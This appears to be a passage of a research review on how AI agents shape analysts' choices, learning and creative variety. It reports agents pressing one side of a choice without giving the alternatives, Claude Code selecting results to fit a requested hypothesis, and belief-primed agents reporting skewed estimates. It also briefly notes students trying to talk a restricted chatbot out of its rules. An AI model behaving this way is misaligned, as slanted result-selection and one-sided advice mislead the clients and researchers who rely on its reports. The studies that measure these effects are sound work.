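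Participants' attitudes were a poor guide to how they worked. Those who trusted AI more at the start were more confident in their results, but the results were no better. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved in the task than they had said they usually were, and none was more involved. So a company may need to do more than ask its staff whether they supervise their agents closely. The study covers one task at one company, though, and participants had only 30 minutes, which left little time to check anything.

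Judgment calls are even harder to catch at review than mistakes. A colleague who checks the farm analysis for errors will find nothing wrong with using yield per hectare. They will notice the choice only if they know that yield per unit of cost was an option and would have changed the recommendation.

### What agents choose on their own

The trial's agents argued for a side because they were instructed to. An ordinary agent might argue less forcefully, but it wouldn't be neutral. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned side, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. In the trial, coin flips assigned the sides, so the agent's influence went in both directions. An ordinary agent would push most of its users the same way, so ten teams that used it might agree and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

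Agents' choices can also depend on details that have nothing to do with the question. *Three tips we learnt from benchmarking Claude as a quant analyst* describes tests that Nesta, a British innovation foundation, built from its past projects. In one, Claude had to estimate how features of a survey affected people's answers. It reported effects for individuals every time it worked in the programming language R, but effects for the population as a whole when it worked in Python. Neither choice is wrong. Nesta attributes the difference to which software packages are popular in each language.

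In another test, Claude combined messy spreadsheets into one dataset. It did this perfectly when the figures were defined the same way throughout. When the definition changed partway through and the instructions said only to handle any such changes appropriately, every run returned a dataset that looked clean but was wrong. About 20% of runs succeeded when the instructions gave the year of the change, and all runs succeeded when the instructions specified the exact change.

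Claude also missed a problem that undermined a whole analysis. Nesta's analysts had concluded that the core assumptions behind a before-and-after comparison didn't hold. None of Claude's runs reached that conclusion, even when its model and estimates were almost identical to theirs. Some runs mentioned concerns, but most described the evidence as reassuring or inconclusive. Nesta first ran its tests on Claude Opus 4.6 and saw no improvement with the newer Fable 5. These are one organisation's internal tests, but they use real projects whose difficulties its staff already understood.

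Two other studies used a question on which human researchers had already disagreed: whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In an earlier project, 73 teams had analysed the same survey data and produced estimates of the effect that ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, had Claude Code and Codex each analyse the data 20 times. Both mostly produced estimates close to the human teams', and neither settled on a single method. Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per run and Codex about 18.

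The researchers then told the agents to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates barely changed, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. Codex's share rose only from 15% to 25%, which could be due to chance.

Claude Code could reach opposite conclusions from similar estimates because it often stopped committing to a standard. Half of its conclusions under the neutral instructions quoted a rule from its plan, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and statistically significant, compared with only two of 20 under the slanted instructions. Here a person's wishes determined the agent's judgment, the reverse of what happened in the trial. In either case, a client who received only the conclusion would see no sign of this influence.

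Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that an agent may favour one result even without being told to. They gave some agents a short statement of pro-immigration beliefs and others an anti-immigration one, and told both groups to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 models over ten rounds and chose one to report. The gap between the two groups' average estimates was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even in data scrambled to remove any real connection between immigration and attitudes.

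Alizadeh and colleagues also gave their agents an anti-immigration belief, but it didn't detectably shift the estimates. This is probably because they averaged over every model an agent ran, while Miao and colleagues looked at the one it chose to report. The chosen results leaned further towards the assigned belief than the average result of the final round did. The choice of which result to report can't explain everything, because agents with opposing beliefs had also come to try different models. The two teams also used different versions of Claude.

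Most of these analyses looked sound on their own. Miao and colleagues gave summaries of 40 analyses from this question and three others to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics. For 78% of them, at least two of three reviewers found no major error. The reviewers often disagreed with one another, so a pass isn't strong evidence that an analysis was sound. But the result is consistent with judgment calls being hard to review, since a reader who sees one reasonable analysis can't tell how many others the agent tried and discarded.

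*Inference after coding agents* (2026) treats an agent as a random process that takes a research question and a dataset and returns an analysis. Anyone who keeps the model, tools and settings fixed can rerun that process to study how the agent selects what to report. This is an advantage over human researchers, who can't repeat an analysis in the same way because they can't forget the first attempt. But if a researcher reads the result and asks for changes, rerunning the agent won't reproduce the researcher's part in the selection.

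### When it is reasonable to follow the agent

Analysts who followed the agent weren't making an error, because both options in each of the trial's choices were defensible. The agent also seems to have helped them avoid technical mistakes. Three of the 50 analysts who used it made serious errors of method or coding, compared with six of the 11 who chose to work without AI. Those 11 also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes against 65. People who decline to use AI may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the agent. But an analyst who ignored its advice on principle might well have produced worse work.

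To decide who should make a choice, it helps to check whether it affects the conclusion. The trial's four choices allow $2^4 = 16$ different analyses of the same data. If the rise in productivity clears the board's threshold in all 16, it hardly matters who picked the measure. If it clears the threshold in only nine, the choices effectively determine the decision. An analyst who settles them with Claude has then answered a question that belongs to the cooperative, such as whether land or money is scarcer. The analyst should probably take the choice back to the board.

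Agents make this test cheap. In Miao and colleagues' study, an agent's full search took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Miao and colleagues measure how unusual a reported result is with the m-value, the probability that a plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme. If three of 100 plausible analyses are at least as favourable to the farm service as the one in the report, the m-value is 0.03, and the board should ask why the analyst chose that one. When they applied the measure to the human teams' immigration results, 13.5% of the results fell in the most extreme 5% of plausible analyses.

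Running every variation of an analysis only helps if the variations are sound. Nesta's agents changed their modelling choices enough to move the main estimate by up to 100%, but none concluded that the assumptions had failed. Someone who knows the data has to judge whether the whole set of analyses makes sense, and can't rely on an agent's confidence to do so.

### Whether closer collaboration reduces the agent's influence

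The analysts in the trial worked alongside their agent, and the agent's assigned side had an effect of 72 points on their choices. If they had delegated the task and accepted the output, the effect would have been 100 points with an agent that always followed its assigned side, but they would have known that the agent made the choices. By this measure, collaboration gave the analysts some control, but much less than their sense of ownership suggested.

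Working more closely with the agent could also increase its influence, because each extra exchange gives it another chance to speak first. The trial's agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and the researchers attributed its influence to "making the case for only one option". An hour of friendly, well-argued advice may be harder to resist than a finished report, though the trial didn't compare the two.

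Involvement seems to help most when the person knows enough to challenge the agent. Four participants in Ma and colleagues' study, all experts, steered the method themselves and questioned the agent's work. They included the only two people in the study who noticed or explicitly avoided the leakage problem, both data scientists. Two novices who read most of the agent's output closely scored only 38% on validity. Asking novices to stay involved may therefore take up their time without giving them much control.

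Who states a view first may matter more than how long the conversation lasts. Analysts who had already stated a view still gave way in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed, while analysts overall followed the agent 86% of the time. The comparison is rough, because there were few such cases and people who speak first may be more sure of themselves. Still, it supports KIberblick's advice to write down one's own preference before consulting the agent.

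Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the person's view first or make the best case for each option. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, thinks users can partly address the problem with standing instructions that tell the agent to point out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. These remedies suit collaboration and agent-led work equally well, and they make more sense than adding more conversation. They are still proposals, since every agent the analysts worked with in the trial argued for one side. Stopping to ask about every choice would also use up the time agents save, so an agent would need to identify the few choices that could change the conclusion and ask about those.

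## What people learn and understand

Most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial could give reasons for their recommendation afterwards, but that doesn't show they could do the next analysis alone. Finishing a piece of work with an agent doesn't guarantee that someone understands it or has gained a skill they can use again.

Suppose an accountant asks an agent for a script that reconciles two ledgers. The task is complete when the script produces the right totals. The accountant understands the script if they can explain why it skips refunds and predict what would happen if the refund codes changed. They have gained a skill if, a month later, they can write a script for different ledgers without the agent.

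Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses the difference between output and skill in symbols. $Y$ is the immediate output, while $K_0$ and $K_1$ are what a person can do unaided before and after a period of using AI. The skill gained is

$$\Delta K = K_1 - K_0$$

To measure $K_1$ properly, researchers have to take the tool away, wait, and set problems the person hasn't seen before. AI companies' usage records contain $Y$ for millions of conversations but don't show $\Delta K$. Experiments can measure $\Delta K$, but they involve about a thousand people at most and usually last an hour or two.

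### Why doing the work can teach more than reviewing it

Learning often lasts longer when practice feels hard than when it goes smoothly, a pattern psychologists call desirable difficulties. Recalling how something works, noticing a mistake and correcting it can feel like obstacles, but Fan argues that they are part of how skill forms. If an agent does these things, the person loses the practice. Someone who reviews a working solution never has to remember how to build it or find out why another approach fails.

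Extra effort helps only if the learner can make use of it. Fan describes a semester-long trial in which 329 students received different kinds of AI feedback. When the AI told students directly what to fix, their odds of revising their work were about three times those of students who got only prompts to reflect on it. Novices often didn't know what to do with those prompts.

### Understanding code that an agent wrote

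In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested whether people understand code they produce with an agent. Fifty-four computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a web game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half the students, chosen at random, worked with an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that couldn't see their code and offered only generic snippets of a few lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

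Agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements. All the students then took an unannounced quiz of 12 questions about their own code. A language model had tailored the questions to each student's program, and students could see only the code extracts included in the questions. The effect sizes in the table are in standard deviations.

| Type of question | Agent users | Chatbot users | Effect size |
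|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that appear in the code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Recognise their own code beside an equivalent version | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a piece of code is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| Predict what a change to the code would do | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Averaged over the four question types, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users about 84%. The gap was largest when users had to recognise their own code, where guessing would score 50%. The wrong option might differ only in the name of a label or the order of a loop, so this gap probably reflects memory for wording. Programmers can usually do without that memory, but not knowing what a piece of code is for is more serious.

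Agent users were as good as the other group at predicting the effect of a change, which is arguably the closest of the four to maintaining software. Balepur and colleagues suggest that these questions may have been too easy, but both groups got a quarter of them wrong. They also suggest that agent users may have understood how the website behaved without understanding its code.

The researchers also left out questions about features a student hadn't attempted. As a result, some chatbot users may not have been asked the hardest questions, though students' scores on the game hardly predicted their comprehension.

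### Extending the code without the agent

Next, all the students had 20 minutes to add a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button, this time with the restricted chatbot. After adjustment for background knowledge, students who had used the agent earlier scored 3.8 percentage points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −16 to 24. That interval is too wide to show which group did better.

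Balepur and colleagues attribute this to two effects that almost cancel out. Agent users started from a better first version, which was worth 17.7 points in the researchers' model. But they understood it less well, which cost them 20.4 points. Everything else added 6.5:

$$17.7 - 20.4 + 6.5 = 3.8$$

The result reverses because controlling for the accuracy of the first version removes the 17.7 points, leaving agent users roughly 14 points behind.

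This adjustment can bias the comparison because the tool itself affected how good the first version was. Background knowledge predicted first-task scores among chatbot users but not among agent users, nearly all of whom scored highly. A chatbot user with a very good first version was therefore probably a strong programmer, so comparing students with equally good first versions tends to compare strong chatbot users with average agent users. That would make the agent look harmful even if it had no effect on understanding. The researchers controlled for background knowledge, but they measured it with a 12-question quiz, which can't capture all of the difference.

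Marks on the second task also depended on the first. Students whose first game couldn't place symbols on the board lost the marks for colouring them, unless they went back and fixed the game. On the other hand, agent users had less practice with the chatbot. They had only a five-minute warm-up, while the other group had already used it for the whole first task.

The unadjusted result is more relevant to someone deciding whether to start with an agent and continue by hand, because they would keep the better first version. The adjusted result helps explain why starting from that version didn't lead to a clearly better extension.

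How students reviewed the agent's work may also matter. The seven who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who let edits through by sending another prompt averaged 62%. However, those who reviewed file by file also knew more to begin with, and even they scored below the chatbot group's average. Supporters of collaboration therefore can't assume that people will learn as much from reviewing work as from doing it.

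The chatbot was deliberately restricted, and five students tried to persuade it to break its rules. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the difference between writing code and delegating it than about a choice people might face between two products. GPT-4.1 is also much less capable than today's models. A current agent could probably build the game from one prompt, leaving the student even less to do. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4. But both were chatbots, so the finding is weak evidence about how replacing a chatbot with an agent would affect learning.

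### Learning a new programming library

Understanding one program is different from learning something that applies to the next. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 programmers, mostly professionals or freelancers, who were learning Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. They had 35 minutes for two short tasks and were told to work as fast as they could. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could write the complete solution.

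All participants then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17, with an effect size of 0.74. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

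The gap was largest on debugging questions, which may be because participants without AI got more practice fixing errors. In the screen recordings, the typical participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Participants could learn the library's main ideas from some of these errors. For example, Trio functions have to be "awaited" before they run, and a programmer who forgets this gets a warning and has to work out what it means. Participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it, so the benefit of working without AI probably comes from solving problems rather than from typing.

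Shen and Tamkin also sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
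| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. People could therefore learn while using AI, and two learned a great deal from code they hadn't written. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. The average for each row is also very uncertain because the groups had only two to seven people.

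People took the quiz right after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much they remembered later. Shen and Tamkin didn't test whether agents reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, but they expect so because people using agents don't have to think as much about what to ask.

Keeping the comparison group away from AI was difficult. In an early pilot, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway. The main study used screen recordings to check for this. With the same problem in mind, Balepur and colleagues gave their comparison group a restricted chatbot instead of no AI.

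### Answers, hints and explanations

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; final version in *PNAS*, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students, that tested whether the design of the tool affects learning. It took place at a large school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with about 50 classrooms and four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

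One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same GPT-4 model but gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
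| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No clear difference |

Bastani and colleagues say students used GPT Base as a "crutch". Both tools used the same model, so the harm came from how the tool gave help, and a developer could avoid most of it by changing the instructions. But GPT Tutor's large advantage in practice brought no measurable gain in the exam, so a teacher who judged the tools by practice scores would have wrongly expected its users to score far higher.

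*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. According to Fan's summary, AI help improved immediate performance across trials with 1,222 participants but lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations. The loss was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

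The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026). In the study, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 standard deviations) higher than the others on a test taken without it, and were still 5.1 points ahead a week later. By then they also wrote clearer and more relevant essays without AI, although the essays they had written with it were only slightly better than the other students'.

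These students used ordinary AI tools, mainly ChatGPT, with no special safeguards. They most often asked for an explanation of a concept. Students with access to AI spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so some of the time they saved went into studying. Those who mostly had AI write for them produced better essays at first, but lost that advantage when they had to write alone.

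The instructions may explain part of the difference from the programming results. Contractor and Reyes told students to learn the subject and linked their pay to performance. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and asked for speed, and Balepur and colleagues asked only for a working game. People may use AI to learn when that is their goal, and otherwise use it just to finish the task. This is a guess, because no experiment has varied the goal while keeping everything else the same. Most paid work, however, is closer to the programming studies.

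### Practice over several years

Skills take years to build, but these experiments last hours or weeks. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for a pattern that AI help would probably leave in practice records: more problems solved on the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem, and fewer quick retries after a failure.

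Some of these users had also reached the finals of elite contests that ban AI and hold supervised qualifying rounds. Among the other users, those who showed the pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, compared with an average gain of 300. Among the finalists, the pattern had no clear relationship with rating gains. In the main university contest, finalists who had started competing after AI coding tools appeared did slightly better if their practice had shifted further towards the pattern. A shift of one standard deviation was associated with their team solving about 0.16 more problems, which is 3% of the average score.

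Yao suggests that people who let AI do their practice for them fail to qualify, so those who remain are the ones who use AI to practise better. This explanation fits both results, but the study doesn't show cause. Yao compares people with similar starting ratings and, for the contest, also within the same university. As a check, Yao looks at users who joined before AI coding tools existed and finds no clear relationship between the pattern and their rating gains or contest scores. These comparisons rule out some explanations, but people who practise in this way may still differ in motivation or coaching.

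There are also reasons to doubt that the pattern measures AI use. Practice habits didn't change abruptly when ChatGPT came out. The difference between newer and older users was largest on fairly hard problems, which AI handled poorly for much of the period, and absent on the easiest ones. This difference could partly reflect a gradual change in how people practise. But Yao found that stronger programmers were no more likely than weaker ones to show the pattern before AI, so it isn't simply a sign of skill.

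Yao also describes a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues on patent lawyers, which is better evidence of causation because access to AI was randomly assigned. Lawyers given AI drafted better while they had it. On a later task without it, only the senior lawyers in that group outperformed the comparison group. The junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly. Some seem to have learned from the AI while others relied on it, and prior expertise may help people learn from it.

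None of this shows that AI is eroding skills across the population, which Fan treats as an open question.

### Whether the lost learning matters

Supporters of delegation can reply that some skills are no longer worth keeping. One of Balepur and colleagues' students asked, "What's the point of learning all this" when AI can build the website? The experiments measure whether people have a skill, not whether it is worth keeping. For example, the finding that agent users couldn't recognise their own code is weak evidence of a real loss. Shen and Tamkin anticipated this objection and left code-writing questions out of their quiz, since AI or a web search can easily fix a syntax error. They tested debugging, reading code and understanding concepts, which people need to supervise AI. This makes their result harder to dismiss, at least while agents need supervision from people who can tell when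 the output is wrong.

A lost skill also matters when the tool isn't available. Yao cites a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found a type of precancerous growth in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods, so something else may have contributed to the drop. In a call centre, by contrast, workers who had used an AI assistant still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. So people can keep some of what they gain from AI, depending on the work and how they use the tool.

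Another reply is that agents let people do work they couldn't do before, as when developers took up new programming languages after adopting Claude Code. Balepur and colleagues' results support this, since novices with the agent submitted games as accurate as those of more knowledgeable students. People who would never have built the game by hand may learn less with the agent than they would by struggling through the task, but more than they would by not building it at all. The experiments can't measure how much more, because every comparison group did the task. Although novices could build the game with the agent, they understood their code less well than experts who also used it.

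The best-supported claim is that well-designed help can teach. The GPT Tutor results show that a different design can prevent most of the harm, and other designs have produced gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (Pardos and Bhandari, 2024) reports on 274 people who practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without help, though it didn't differ significantly from the human-tutor group. Fan also describes a trial in which 968 participants practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures. The participants did the work and the AI commented on it, which is the reverse of delegation.

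A collaborative agent could work like this when the user wants to learn. Agent-led work is less suitable, because an agent that gives people only the steps they already do better than it does leaves them no practice at their weaker skills. It could hand over some steps for practice, but that would slow the task down, and users may not welcome it. When students in Balepur and colleagues' chatbot group were asked which tool they would want for new tasks, they rated the agent 3.9 and the chatbot 2.7 on a five-point scale.

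## What happens to creativity

Learning little from an agent mostly harms the student, but using AI in creative work can also harm other people. AI may improve each person's story or design while making everyone's work more alike, which people can't notice if they see only their own.

### How researchers measure creativity

Creative work has no single correct answer, so researchers ask people to rate how novel and useful it is. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked readers how novel, original and rare a story was. For usefulness, they asked whether it suited its audience and could become a published book. Other researchers average the ratings of several experts in the field, who score each idea independently.

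Such ratings judge one piece of work at a time. Variety belongs to a whole group of works and needs its own measure. A simple one is the Gini–Simpson index,

$$D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of works that use theme $i$. It is the chance that two random draws from the group have different themes, if the same work can come up twice.

Suppose four designers each propose a poster for a library's summer reading campaign, first alone and then with the same AI assistant. The numbers are invented ratings out of 10.

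| Designer | Alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Lighthouse (4) | Treasure map (6) |
| Ben | Picnic (5) | Treasure map (7) |
| Chloe | Detective (5) | Treasure map (6) |
| Dev | Spaceship (6) | Spaceship (7) |

Every designer does better, and the average rises from 5 to 6.5. But $D$ falls from 0.75 to 0.375, and the library now has two themes to choose from instead of four. If treasure maps bore children, three of the four posters will fail.

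For longer texts, researchers usually compare embeddings instead of themes. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Researchers measure variety by the average distance between the lists. This measure doesn't distinguish original ideas from irrelevant ones, so a group that ignores its instructions may score high on variety.

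### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser had 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. A third worked alone. The others could ask GPT-4 for a three-sentence story idea, either once or up to five times. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing who had been offered AI help.

Stories by writers who could get one idea from an AI scored 5.4% higher on novelty and 3.7% higher on usefulness than stories by people working alone. With up to five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. The writers also took a short creativity test, which asks for ten words as different from each other as possible. The gains went mainly to those who had scored low on it, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

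The stories also became more alike. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea brought each story 0.87 points closer to the average of the others, and access to five brought it 0.72 points closer. The scores of stories by unaided writers spanned only about 8 points, so these shifts are roughly a tenth of that range. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer is better off using AI but readers get a narrower choice.

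The individual gain also appears at work. *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with 250 employees of a technology consulting firm, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive ChatGPT for a working week. Supervisors and outside reviewers rated the ChatGPT group's ideas as more novel and practical. According to Tulane University's *New Tulane study finds generative AI can boost employee creativity* (2025), the benefit depended on whether employees thought critically about their own work. A meta-analysis cited in *Partnering with Generative AI* also found consistent gains from creating with language models.

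### Ghostwriters and sounding boards

These experiments compared people who had AI with people who didn't. *Large Language Model in Creative Work* (Chen and Chan, 2024) also varied what the AI did. Experts and non-experts wrote advertising copy alone, with a language model that did most of the writing (a "ghostwriter"), or with one that commented on what they had written (a "sounding board"). Chen and Chan then ran the ads on major social media platforms and counted clicks.

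Using a model as a sounding board improved non-experts' advertisements and brought their content closer to what experts wrote. Using it as a ghostwriter didn't significantly help anyone and made experts' advertisements worse. Clicks are a better test of an advertisement than a panel's opinion, but they measure attention rather than originality. The models are several generations old. A current one might write better copy than many experts, so ghostwriting may no longer make their advertisements worse.

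A larger experiment in *Partnering with Generative AI* did find a benefit from letting AI do the writing. In it, 486 people in Britain thought of new uses for car parts, such as cameras or speakers. Most of those with AI used GPT-4.1 in one of three structured ways: it rewrote their idea, offered suggestions, or gave them facts and analogies and then asked questions. Others had an ordinary chat assistant or no AI. Four people from a car manufacturer's innovation department rated the ideas. In the table, variety is an idea's average distance from the rest of its group, and ownership is how much people felt the idea was theirs.

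| Way of working | Quality | Variety | Ownership (out of 7) | Mental workload (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| AI rewrites the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| AI asks questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |
| AI offers suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Ordinary chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |

Rewriting produced the best ideas with the least effort, but the ideas were about 10% less varied than those of people without AI. Questions also improved quality, and made the ideas about 10% more varied. For instance, one participant wanted to use car cameras for video calls, then turned the idea into a personal security system after the AI mentioned that the cameras work in low light and infrared.

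The design favoured this result, because people in the rewriting group could enter only ten words before the AI took over. A second experiment removed that difference by limiting everyone with a structured form of AI help to 15 words at the start. Its 640 participants invented products for university students. Questions and one-step rewriting now improved quality by the same amount, about half a standard deviation. One-step rewriting again produced the least varied ideas of any form of AI help, but suggestions and ordinary chat now produced more varied ideas than questions did. When the AI rewrote the idea in several steps, with the person choosing between options, the ideas were about as varied as with questions.

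The evidence against one-step rewriting is fairly strong, but the best alternative seems to depend on the task. The researchers suggest that some of the variety seen with ordinary chat may have come from people who didn't follow the instructions.

### Brainstorming and execution

AI can also help at different stages of the same project. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process*, split poster design into brainstorming, which ended with a preliminary design, and execution, which produced the final version. They randomly assigned designers to have access to an image generator for brainstorming, execution, both or neither. Three design professionals rated the work from each stage for novelty, relevance and complexity on seven-point scales.

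In the first study, 192 students made posters to promote a rural county in China. The 84 who were studying design counted as experts. Brainstorming with AI raised novelty by 76% and complexity by 97%, with no significant difference between experts and novices, and took a few extra minutes. During execution, novices with AI improved their posters by 0.6 points more for novelty and 1.0 more for complexity than novices without it. Experts gained about 0.2 on each, which wasn't statistically significant, and took 57% longer.

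In the second study, 120 working designers made a real advertisement for a farm product, using Midjourney V6.1, a much newer image generator. The table shows novelty relative to the work of designers who had no AI. The last column is the sum of the other two, so it is approximate.

| AI available for | Preliminary design | Change during execution | Final design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming only | +2.7 | −1.1 | +1.6 |
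| Execution only | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| Both stages | +2.6 | −1.0 | +1.6 |

Designers who brainstormed with AI lost some of their lead during execution but still finished well ahead. Part of the early lead may have come from polish, since designers using an image generator have a finished-looking picture when others have only a sketch. Using AI for execution as well did not make the final design more novel.

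The claim that AI helps only novices with execution is less secure. In the first study, the difference between novices and experts was statistically significant for complexity but not for novelty or relevance. In the second, professionals' estimated gain in novelty from using AI during execution was 0.6 (95% confidence interval about −0.1 to 1.3), the same as the novices' in the first study, so professionals may benefit too. The effect on time is clearer, as professionals who used AI only for execution spent about 15 minutes longer on that stage.

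Hou and colleagues recommend that design companies use AI for brainstorming. Their evidence supports this for a company that wants one good poster. But they rated each poster separately, as Tang and colleagues did with stories in the Human Tool experiment, so their results don't show whether the posters became more alike.

### Where a person's ideas survive

For variety across a group, however, the evidence favours people doing the early thinking. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having people and AI agents pass stories along a chain. One contributor planned the story, another wrote it, and two rounds of review and revision followed. Some chains had only people, some had only agents, and in the rest people took a single role and agents did everything else. The data cover 333 people and 427 stories, counting each draft and revision.

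Independent readers rated the all-agent stories as more creative than the all-human ones, but the agents' stories were less varied. Putting a person in charge of the plan raised variety and kept creativity at the agents' level. The extra variety remained after agents did the later work. Having people do the revisions also raised variety, but lowered creativity. Having people write or review the draft made much less difference to variety.

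This may be partly because people more often removed or transformed parts of a story, while agents tended to keep what was there and elaborate on it. An unusual plan would therefore tend to survive, whereas an unusual comment at the review stage might change only a detail. Li and colleagues had only 21 to 24 complete chains of each kind, so the difference between roles needs to be replicated. Still, the planning result is encouraging for agent-led work, since an agent could run nearly the whole process without narrowing the results as much if it first asks the person for the idea.

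*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens as more people adopt the same agent. One task was to explain why stars were disappearing from the sky one by one. People suggested that aliens were draining the stars' energy, or that an artist was erasing an illusion. Alibaba's Qwen3 model produced a drifting sheet, a living sheet and a living wave of dark matter.

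Let $x$ be the share of people who use the agent. Two works picked at random may both come from people working alone, both from users of the agent, or one from each, so the group's variety is

$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_H + 2x(1-x) D_{HA} + x^2 D_A$$

Here $D_H$ is the variety among works made without AI, $D_A$ is the variety among works made with AI, and $D_{HA}$ is the average difference between a work made without AI and a work made with it.

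Consider a hypothetical case where $D_H = 0.60$, $D_A = 0.40$ and $D_{HA} = 0.65$. When a quarter of people use the agent, variety is 0.61, slightly higher than the 0.60 without it. Variety falls to 0.58 when half use it and 0.40 when everyone does. The first few agent-assisted works add something new, but variety falls as they become common. In this case, a company that tried out an assistant with a quarter of its staff would see better work and no loss of variety.

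In the real data, variety generally fell as people used the agent more, while average quality improved. Variety fell most when people copied the agent's answer. It fell less when people edited the agent's draft or the agent finished theirs, but it was still lower than among people working alone. Quality was higher when the agent finished a person's draft than when a person edited the agent's, but having the agent finish saved the person hardly any time. People in a hurry may therefore prefer to edit the agent's draft, even though the quality is lower.

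Nguyen and colleagues calculated these curves by collecting works made in each way and combining them using the formula. They did not observe adoption itself. In a real company or online community, people would also see and imitate each other's work, which could make the loss of variety larger or smaller.

### Newer models and varied prompts

The sameness effect has persisted in studies from 2026, although its size depends heavily on how people and AI divide the work. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) tested models directly by giving 10 of them, including leading commercial ones, writing prompts from an online forum and comparing the results with human stories from the forum. The human stories were far more varied than the models' stories. Two common remedies did little to close the gap: telling the model what to avoid and raising its temperature, a setting that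 makes the choice of each token more random.

Some evidence suggests that the loss of variety is not universal. *The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025) found that most models produced varied results when they continued the same story several times. A few converged early, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which had a convergence rate of 70% by the third paragraph. These results may still be compatible with a loss of variety overall, because a model can vary what happens next and still be less varied than a crowd of human writers.

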